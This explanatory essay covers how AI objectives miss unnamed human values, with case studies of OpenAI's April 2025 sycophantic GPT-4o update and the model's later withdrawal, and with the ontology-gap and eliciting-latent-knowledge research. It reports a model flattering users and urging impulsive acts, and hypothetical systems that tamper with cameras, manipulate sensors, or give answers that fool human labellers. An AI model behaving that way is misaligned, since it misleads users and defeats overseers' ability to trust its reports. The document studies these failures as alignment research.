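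But people also copied criteria from the answers they read. A dietitian who had read answers with bullet points decided that all answers should have them. A teacher who had seen an answer praise a student's correct reasoning added that answers should do so. The criteria written by experts, lay users and language models became more alike after they read the answers, and Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the drift is a form of overfitting, in which people fit their standards to the examples they happen to see.

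Their design leaves that question open, because everyone in a field saw the same answers. A better test would be to give different groups different answers and see whether they arrive at the same criteria. The same doubt applies to the objectives that students in Bond and colleagues' study ticked but hadn't written down. Some were surely the students' own, but others may only have sounded sensible when they read them. An overseer who adds every newly noticed criterion to the objective will add some of both kinds.

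Some of the apparent drift may also be plain inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them it would be repeated. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. Participants gave originality, clarity and six other qualities about the same importance both times. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings, and its apparent improvement vanished once they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's ratings. That correction is uncertain because the average change was small enough to be chance. Participants also had no way to add a ninth quality, so the study can help show whether people apply known criteria consistently, but not how they find new ones.

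### From a name to a score

Even when people can name a criterion, a check for it may not measure what they mean. All nine participants in the EvalGen study had a criterion against hashtags, but they meant different things by it. If a tweet contained #Nike, one wanted the model to ignore Nike, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the character "#". This worked only for the second participant, and more grading wouldn't have helped the first, because every candidate check was based on the same misinterpretation. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

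Szymanski and colleagues likewise found that participants had clear likes and dislikes but struggled to turn them into statements that someone could mark true or false. Some left a criterion vague on purpose, to flag a point that people ought to discuss. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, accepts that criteria should come from looking at outputs, but argues that a scoring rule also has to separate good outputs from middling ones, handle criteria that interact, and cover every input, including unusual ones.

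### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began rolling the update back. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

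OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely when they score well on a combination of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give in ChatGPT, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", even though that signal remained part of the objective.

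The usual checks found little wrong. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions, users seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. One would expect these results if flattery affected users without their noticing.

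OpenAI also ran a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that feeling alone, and it decided to launch.

The launch process gave the testers' feeling little weight. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, and personality problems could not formally block one. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, so the testers had no number to compare with the A/B results.

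Vocal users complained immediately. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

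The version OpenAI restored in the rollback also had the problem. It dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among those that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y". GPT-4o stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

The attribute in this case, sycophancy, already had a name, and OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Anthropic, a rival, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

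The two accounts disagree about whether the testers recognised the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. On that account, people noticed something but didn't connect it with a word they already knew. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this very version. If so, the team had noticed and named the problem but lacked a score for it, or a rule that let its judgement count without one. The second account is more specific and fits with the work on sycophancy tests already under way. On either account, knowing the word wasn't enough for the company to prevent the problem.

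The case is also only weak evidence that such feelings deserve trust in general. It is famous because the testers were right. Nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about updates that then cause no trouble, so it is hard to say how much a vague objection should weigh against good A/B test results. It should probably weigh more when the test measures approval and the suspected fault is one that people enjoy.

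A test for sycophancy can miss much of what people mean by the word. Cheng and colleagues point out that earlier research had defined sycophancy as agreement with a user's explicit claims. If a user says they think they did something wrong and the model assures them they didn't, the model has disagreed with the user, so it passes under that definition. To catch such cases, they measured how often a model endorses what the user did. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

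## Values that people name only after losing them

People find a word for some attributes only after those attributes have started to disappear. Sycophancy was different, because ChatGPT's users and makers already had the word when they needed it.

### Why a secure value can go without a name

People need words mainly to tell things apart, so they have no occasion to mention an attribute that never varies. Nobody said "acoustic guitar" until there were electric guitars, and nobody needed the phrase "chronological feed" while every feed showed the newest posts first.

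It also leaves no trace in their choices. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of attributes, and a researcher tries to infer the weights by watching someone choose between options a and b. The person prefers a whenever

w<sub>1</sub>(a<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>) + w<sub>2</sub>(a<sub>2</sub> − b<sub>2</sub>) + …

is positive. If all the options contain the same amount of attribute 2, its term is always zero, and the choices fit any weight w<sub>2</sub> from nothing to enormous. Morris and colleagues could estimate how much people cared about particular features of a home only because the homes differed in those features. If every home had safe drinking water, the choices would reveal nothing about how much people value it.

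People with limited attention often have little reason to monitor an attribute that is plentiful and stable. In the recommender example, well-being became the most sensitive attribute only after the system had used some of it up. Ignoring an attribute becomes a problem when a system begins to trade it away, because its weight then matters and nobody has had a chance to learn that weight.

If this explanation is right, people should find a word for an attribute, or start to insist on that word, soon after the attribute begins to vary. Three cases allow a rough test, although they are well documented because somebody did find a word.

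### Privacy in 1890

In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that the common law should protect people from publicity they had not agreed to. They blamed "instantaneous photographs" and newspapers that had turned gossip into a trade. Their argument came after people had begun to lose an older protection. When a portrait required a willing sitter, they pointed out, people could protect themselves through their agreement with the photographer, but newer cameras could take a picture without the subject knowing.

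But privacy already had a name. Warren and Brandeis quote an English judge, Lord Cottenham, who had said four decades earlier that "privacy is the right invaded". That case concerned etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. Privacy had no legal standing of its own, and courts had usually protected it as property or by finding that someone had broken a confidence.

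Property law was a poor substitute for a right to privacy. Warren and Brandeis imagine a man who writes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. He wants to keep this private, but owning the words wouldn't stop a newspaper from reporting the fact. Some judges had taken the property theory literally and refused to protect private letters that had no literary value. In effect, the courts were using property as a proxy for privacy. This worked tolerably while most intrusions involved manuscripts, but how much it left out became clear once there were cameras and a popular press.

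So the new technology prompted people to turn a familiar word into a rule that judges could apply, which is closer to scoring a value than to naming it. People may also have come to value privacy more. Warren and Brandeis thought modern life had made people more sensitive to publicity and more in need of solitude. If so, an overseer who carefully listed everyone's values in 1850 would have given privacy a lower weight, and might have been right at the time.

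### Homesick at home

A word was more clearly missing in the Upper Hunter, a farming region of New South Wales, Australia. By the late 1990s, open-cut coal mines there covered more than 500 square kilometres, according to an article in The Conversation by Glenn Albrecht, an environmental philosopher who worked nearby. Residents would phone him for help opposing the mines and the pollution from power stations. Albrecht (2005) recalls in *Solastalgia* that he could hear their distress over the phone. It resembled homesickness, but they had never left home. He and his wife went through possible words, and in 2003 he coined "solastalgia", from *solace*, *desolation* and the Greek for pain.

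That year Albrecht and his colleagues interviewed more than 50 people in the region. He reports that they mostly expressed their distress in very general terms or through gestures. One woman whose land bordered a mine clenched her fist to show how her stomach felt when she woke at night.

In the same interviews, people could already name much of what troubled them, such as noise, asthma, land they couldn't sell and companies that wouldn't listen. The new word, "solastalgia", tied these complaints together. The evidence that it captured a distinct experience is thin, because the interviewees had volunteered and Albrecht selected passages to illustrate a concept he already had. The word also doesn't specify what would prevent the suffering it names, so a mine planner who wanted to avoid causing solastalgia would still have to find out which features of the valley had given people solace.

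### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), published the next day, quotes OpenAI's release notes, which listed GPT-4o among several models due for retirement. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and users could now compare it with its replacement.

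Fortune (2025) reported that the outcry over GPT-5 was about its persona rather than bugs or broken features. Users found it colder and likened it to an "overworked secretary". Within days, OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back.

According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, OpenAI had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome a better model, and had not considered the attachments some users had formed. Sam Altman described a different oversight in remarks quoted by Futurism. He said OpenAI had been thinking about people who felt they had a relationship with ChatGPT, but that hundreds of millions of others had no such relationship and "did get very used to" the way it responded. These users best fit the idea of a secure value, because they had little reason to remark on the model's manner until it changed.

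Yet Altman also admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated how much" the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, as NE Herald reported in *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash, assures warmer tone* (2025). By that account, the company knew about these qualities but gave them too little weight. It also had precedents to learn from. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, recalls that users of the companion app Replika grieved in 2023 when its maker removed erotic role-play.

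Lai studied 1,482 English posts under the hashtag #Keep4o from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many users also objected to losing their choice of model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one wrote. Posts that mentioned lost choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7 percent against 14.9 percent). People rarely discuss being able to pick a model while they can still do it. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are hardly typical users.

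For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the independent researcher Yiwen Wu collected 61,846 posts from the same movement up to March 2026. About 60 percent of those clear enough to classify gave no explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. These users may still have been able to say what they had lost, since someone who passes on a petition doesn't need to explain it. Among posts that did give reasons, 37 percent mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 31 percent mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers.

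Many users said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running three OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and having an AI judge score all 2,100 replies. Empathy scores averaged 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could be due to chance. But GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). Keeman and Keeman conclude that users felt this shift and called it lost empathy.

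That may be so, but the test could easily have missed what users meant. Every model was told to "be warm", which would tend to hide differences in how warm they were without the instruction. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the GPT-5 whose launch set off the protest, and scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences to show. Either way, an overseer who took the complaint at face value and added this empathy score to the objective would have found nothing to fix.

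### Gaps that security doesn't explain

In all three cases, people had ordinary words close to what they were losing, such as privacy, home and warmth, and the loss led them to build a demand around those words. Sometimes people lack even a close word, and they can suffer for generations before they have one.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker retells the story of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept touching her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for her reason, so she gave "personal reasons", and the authorities turned her down. Women who met to discuss her case found that they had all had similar experiences, which they decided to call "sexual harassment". Fricker calls this gap *hermeneutical* because it lies in the concepts a society shares for making sense of experience.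 It becomes an injustice when it persists because the people who need the missing concept have little say in forming the shared ones.

Nothing here was secure, and the women had noticed the harm long before it had a name, so a lack of variation can't explain why the name was missing. It was missing because each woman had been dealing with the harm alone, and the people with the most influence over the shared vocabulary had little need for the word. The philosopher Rebecca Mason has objected that Wood understood well enough what was happening to her, and that the gap lay in what others were equipped to understand. This objection is rather hopeful for an AI system, because if the overseer is a company, the people the system affects may already use the missing term, and the company can ask them.

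Asking people what they have lost doesn't help when nobody remembers the earlier state. In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures decline from there. He describes a colleague's grandfather who was annoyed in the 1920s by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden. By the time Pauly wrote, the tuna had disappeared from those waters.

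If a fish stock shrinks by 1 percent a year, a scientist with a 30-year career sees it fall by about a quarter. After three successive careers of that length, 60 percent of the fish are gone, but none of the three scientists has seen the stock fall by more than about a quarter.

Objective revision guarantees steady improvement only if the system changes the world slowly between rounds, but slow change gives people time to get used to a loss they have no name for. OpenAI's abrupt switch provoked a protest within hours, while the same change spread over two years of small updates might have provoked none. Historical cases can't show how common unnoticed losses are, because people don't campaign over losses they haven't noticed.

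### The option to wait

Naming a value after a permanent loss doesn't restore what was lost. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by Claude Henry introduced an argument from environmental economics for caution in such cases. The argument rests on *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

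Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. In each of two periods, someone decides whether to preserve a piece of land or permanently convert it. The benefits of the second period are uncertain at first, but the decision maker learns them just before the second choice.

Suppose converting the land yields 3 now and 6 later. The land also has an attribute that will turn out later to be worth 20, with probability 0.25, or nothing. It can be worth 20 only if the land is still intact.

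| Plan | Paid now | Expected later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert now | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0 | 6, the better of 6 and 5 | 6 |
| Wait, then learn | 0 | 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 6 = 9.5 | 9.5 |

Someone who waits without learning has to compare 6 from conversion with an average of 5 from preservation, so they convert anyway and have merely lost the first payment. Someone who learns can preserve the land in the one case in four where it is worth 20 and convert it in the others. In Fisher's formula, where E stands for the expected value, the option is worth

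E[max(convert, preserve)] − max(E[convert], E[preserve]) = 9.5 − 6 = 3.5.

It can never be negative, because a decision maker is free to ignore what they learn.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe quasi-option value as a tax that corrects a careless calculation. An analyst who forgets about learning values conversion at 9 and waiting at 6, and so converts. A tax of 3.5 lowers the value of conversion to 5.5, which makes waiting the better choice. They warn against confusing this tax with the net advantage of waiting, which here is only 0.5 and can be negative. If conversion yielded 4 now instead of 3, the quasi-option value would still be 3.5, but converting at once would be right, since it would be worth 10 against 9.5 for waiting.

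### Where the argument fails for an unnamed value

The calculation needs a probability and a worth for something that somebody has already described. With learning, waiting beats converting when

p × (V − 6) > 3,

where V is what the attribute may prove to be worth and p is the probability that it does. For a V of 20, p has to be above about 0.21. A person who has never thought of the attribute doesn't give it a low probability. They leave it out, which has the same effect as setting p to zero. The quasi-option value then vanishes, waiting is worth 6 with or without learning, and the analysis recommends immediate conversion.

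They could add a line for "some value nobody has thought of". If its probability is 1 percent, V has to exceed 306 to justify waiting, but they have no evidence for estimating either number. Someone who favours conversion could also add a line for its unimagined benefits. Formal models of unawareness try to make this reasoning more rigorous.

The other failure occurs when waiting brings no new information. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone is worth something only because the decision maker learns by waiting. If people haven't noticed a value because nothing has yet disturbed it, they learn nothing about it from another year without disturbance. Waiting is then worth 6 and converting is worth 9, but converting reveals the value too late to save it.

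Fisher and Hanemann use the term "dependent learning" for cases where only development yields the information, and agree that it strengthens the case for some development. They think such cases are fairly rare in environmental decisions, because research can usually supply the answer separately. A biologist can study whether the plants in a forest have medicinal uses without cutting the forest down. Their argument is reasonable for a value that people have named but not yet measured, such as medicinal use, but nobody can design a study of an attribute they haven't conceived. Still, people can learn from losses elsewhere. OpenAI could have studied the Replika protests without withdrawing anything from its own users.

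### Losing a little first

If only a loss can reveal the value, the best plan may be to lose a little of it on purpose. Suppose that converting a tenth of the land is enough to reveal what the rest is worth, and that all payoffs scale with area. The tenth pays 0.3 now. Later, the decision maker either keeps the other nine tenths or converts them, and the expected total is

0.3 + 0.25 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 6) + 0.75 × 6 = 9.45,

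nearly as good as learning for free. If the decision maker can also restore the tenth at no cost, the total rises to 9.8.

A trial of this kind doesn't require anyone to describe the value in advance, but it still needs a justification. If the land turns out to have no hidden value, the cautious plan yields 6.3, whereas immediate conversion would have yielded 9. Someone who can't think of anything the trial might reveal will regard the difference as waste.

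A loss may also be too small for people to learn anything from it. Fisher and Hanemann make the general point that, under dependent learning, the right amount of early development depends on how quickly further development stops adding information. Clearing a tenth of a forest may show nothing if the animals that matter move to the rest. People in a trial must also notice the loss. When OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small share of users in April 2025, those users seemed to like it.

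A company can keep an exact copy of software it replaces, which it can't do with land. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days without knowing what people had valued in it, because the stored model contained every attribute, named or not. The mining companies in the Upper Hunter had no copy of the valley, so they could rebuild only what they knew to list, and the residents Albrecht interviewed were unimpressed with the result.

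OpenAI later stopped offering the old model and relied on its own list of what users had valued in it. When it announced GPT-4o's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that users had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth", and that newer models now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It added that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This suggests that most people had found the replacement good enough or had stopped minding, although OpenAI had given the old model back only to paying users. For some users, the list was still incomplete. Protest peaked around the retirement on 13 February 2026, and across the eight months that Wu studied, 28 percent of the posts that gave a reason said that no other model was an adequate substitute.

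## When a human concept has no match in the system's model of the world

Suppose the overseer of the news feed can now name "well-being" and wants to add it to the proxy objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the overseer can add it directly, because the overseer and the system describe the world with the same list of attributes. A real recommender may represent a user only as a few hundred learned numbers that help it predict clicks. Someone would have to specify which function of those numbers corresponds to well-being, and there may not be one.

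An *ontology* is the set of objects, variables and relations that a person or system uses to model the world. An *ontology gap* occurs when a concept in one ontology has no clear counterpart in another.

### Missing concepts and misleading words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. Some concepts belong only to people. For example, a recommender that models only clicks has no concept for the solace that a valley gives its residents. Others belong only to machines. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with move 37, and people have yet to understand the general idea behind it. People can sometimes learn machine concepts, though. Other researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught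 them to four grandmasters.

Even where human and machine concepts overlap, a word may cover different cases for the machine. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network, since called the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give such a unit its own label, because people may assume from the human word that the unit matches their concept. They expect careful inspection to reveal differences even between concepts that seem to match, though they take this as a premise and did not measure it.

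A mismatch is hardest to catch when a person and the system use the same word for different concepts. An engineer who looks for a missing concept will have trouble finding it, which signals a problem, but a familiar word makes the request appear to succeed. *Alignment Games* (2026) describes the same danger in joint work between people and AI systems, where shared language can hide different interpretations of the concepts that guide the task.

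Human languages have such gaps too. *Language Unalignability* (2026) considers every possible map between the uses of a concept in one language and the uses of its counterpart in another, and calls the pair unalignable if even the best map exceeds one of two tolerances. Honorifics are unalignable when the other language has few of them, because any translation merges uses that speakers distinguish. Gaps can also arise over time, as with the Chinese word *qing*, which has changed so much over roughly two millennia that a single foreign word can match at most one period of its use.

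### A system that replaces its own model

A machine's concepts can change quickly. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose programmer has defined its utility function on the states of one model. If the agent adopts a better model, the old utility function may not apply to anything in it. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and its programmer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. After the agent switches to quantum mechanics, its model may contain no atoms.

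A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining utility over the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this option because readings are only a proxy for changes in the environment, and the agent might manipulate them.

De Blanc's method translates the old utility function instead. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability that an action will move the system from any state to any other, and the probability of every sensor reading in each state. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a second map in the other direction. If the maps are good, translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the prediction back should give a result close to the new model's direct prediction. The same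 should hold when starting from the old model.

The method calculates each discrepancy as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It adds up the discrepancies in both directions, for actions and for sensor readings, and searches for the maps with the smallest total. The value of a new state s is then U(φ(s)), the old utility averaged over the old states that φ assigns to s.

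De Blanc tests this on a corridor. The agent models the corridor as four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. Its last column adds a goal that de Blanc did not test, staying in the left half of the corridor.

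| Cell in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the left half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged because the sensors identify the right end in both models. Cells 2 and 4 look alike, but the agent can tell them apart by taking one step towards the nearer end. The middle cell has no counterpart, and the map splits it almost evenly between two old cells, so an agent with the second goal would count it as half a success. That compromise is sensible, but it doesn't come from anything the programmer wanted. The total that the method minimizes doesn't include utility, so the search doesn't favour the distinctions the programmer cares about over those that don't matter.

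De Blanc acknowledges other weaknesses. The search ended in several different local optima, solutions that no small change improves. The method is ad hoc, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions never change, and is computationally intractable for large models.

### Values defined inside a human's model

De Blanc's programmer had at least written the old model down, but an overseer's model of the world exists only in the overseer's head. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are defined within that model. People value trees, friends and the happiness of others, not the patterns of light on the retina from which they infer them. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "corresponds"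 means.

Sometimes a human concept matches nothing in the system's model of the world. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't settle for falsely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI system has nothing to optimize. The concept "tree" is more likely to have a match, because it picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Even an alien with a radically different model of the world could notice that examining one tree helps it predict what the next will be like.

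A system that is trying to help then has two bad options. If it plans with the human's model, its predictions may be wrong. If it plans with a better model, that model may not contain the variables the human values.

Asking people to rank the system's plans doesn't solve this problem, because some plans involve things that people's model of the world doesn't include. A premodern person, for example, might have had no concept of genetic engineering. If the system instead shows people pictures of the outcomes, they will rank them by what they notice. Wentworth imagines a system that learns from such rankings to keep mass killings out of the news.

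Wentworth also points out that people value things they will never think about, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never meet. A person's utility can therefore depend on a variable they never compute, which is one way an attribute can matter to an overseer who has no word for it.

### A reporter that predicts what people would say

Even if the system's model contains what the overseer cares about, the overseer still has to extract it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the difficulty using the SmartVault, an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast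 still looks perfect.

The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast the picture correctly. So Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label confidently.

Two different reporters would answer every training question correctly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model into human terms and reads off the answer. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person who saw the video and the actions would give. The two disagree only where that person would be wrong, and because people supplied the training labels, the data contain no correct labels for those cases. If the labellers make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

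Better labels help only partly. A person who secretly operates the vault can label tricks that an observer would miss, and people with AI assistants could label still more. But for each proposal, Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that simulates a better-informed person. This reporter makes no errors in training but fails once the system exploits something that the simulated person doesn't understand either.

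In the hardest version of the problem, the model that predicts best contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify the functions that translate between two models, or to show that such functions exist. They offer only the intuition that both models predict well because they correspond to the same reality.

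The overseer of a feed could face the same problem. An engineer who adds "well-being" to the objective might train a reporter on users whose state is obvious to a clinician. If training produces a human simulator, the objective will reward whatever makes a user look well to someone reading the record. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiment rated answers more highly when the AI model endorsed their behaviour, and a reporter that predicts such ratings would reproduce their error.

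Researchers have made some headway. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to rewarding reporters whose answers differ between worlds that look identical on camera, since a human simulator answers the same in both. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, usually recovered the correct answer anyway. But every question was in human terms, so these results are more relevant to dishonest output than to missing concepts. Nearly five years after the original report, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still starts from the distinction between the two reporters.

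Even a perfect direct translator answers only the questions people ask it, so an overseer who can't say what the feed is losing has no question to ask.

### Do different minds form the same concepts?

This would matter less if capable systems ended up with much the same concepts as people. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, suggests they might. It holds that as models grow, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text.

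Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the evidence was an artifact of how researchers measured similarity. Some common measures give even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples, so wide models look alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance in deeper models because there are more layers to compare.

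Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data to destroy any real correspondence, measured similarity again, and counted only the similarity above this baseline. The convergence in global structure largely disappeared, but the models' neighbourhoods, meaning the few items closest to a given item, still overlapped. Two unrelated models share on average k/(n − 1) of an item's k nearest neighbours among n items, which is 1 percent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items. Real models shared significantly more than this, but their distances between items didn't match.

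*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise finds that structure converges more than exact geometry. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. In models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, convergence was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, so part of the similarity comes from shared architecture.

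*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) recovers a shared space from different people's brain activity without matching up the stimuli they saw. This is encouraging, but it concerns agreement between humans, who have similar brains and similar lives.

Agreement about which things are similar would help an overseer find the region of a system's model that lies near "sleeping well" and "seeing friends", but it would help much less in finding where well-being stops. This limit is serious because optimization pushes the world towards unusual states, where the boundary matters most. Similar structure also does not settle what a representation is about, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues.

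### A condition that guarantees translation

Wentworth has since looked for conditions under which a concept is certain to carry over. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

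- *Mediation*: given Λ, X<sub>1</sub> carries no further information about X<sub>2</sub>.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Any small chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motion of molecules in one chunk carries almost no information about their motion in a distant one.

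Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent variable Bob might use that also satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must account for all the information that X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> share. That information includes Λ, since either part reveals it, so Bob's variable determines Λ. They also prove the converse, that Alice can be sure of a translation only if each part alone determines Λ, because Bob could use either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> as his latent variable.

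The results tolerate small errors. In the worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing only the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, out of a possible 1, about which side was more common in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

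Natural latents don't always exist, and attributes that people value may often fail the test. Let X<sub>1</sub> be a user's clicks and X<sub>2</sub> the user's messages to friends. If well-being shows clearly in the messages but only faintly in the clicks, it isn't redundant. Bob can then use the clicks as his latent variable and predict the messages from them as well as Alice does. But nobody can determine the user's well-being from that variable.

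An attribute that has never varied passes the test trivially, because anyone can infer a constant from any data. But neither agent learns from this what the attribute is worth or what losing it would look like.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to discover which words refer to which latent variables. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by someone who had been studying their work, criticizes it for having too few worked examples and tying the mathematics too loosely to them.

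### What language models share with the people who wrote their text

Language models learn from human text, so one might expect them to share human vocabulary. An overseer can put "well-being" in an instruction, and a good model will use the word sensibly in almost any sentence.

Recent work at Anthropic suggests that the overlap extends beyond output to the model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in English, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance. Just before Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet with the word "rabbit", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse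 and fed the difference back into the model, which made it switch to the new rhyme about half the time.

So ordinary English can describe much of what happens inside a language model. The descriptions usually get the theme right, though they sometimes contain false details. The 20 to 40 percent of the variance they miss may be noise, or it may include concepts for which English has no words, and the variance figure doesn't show which.

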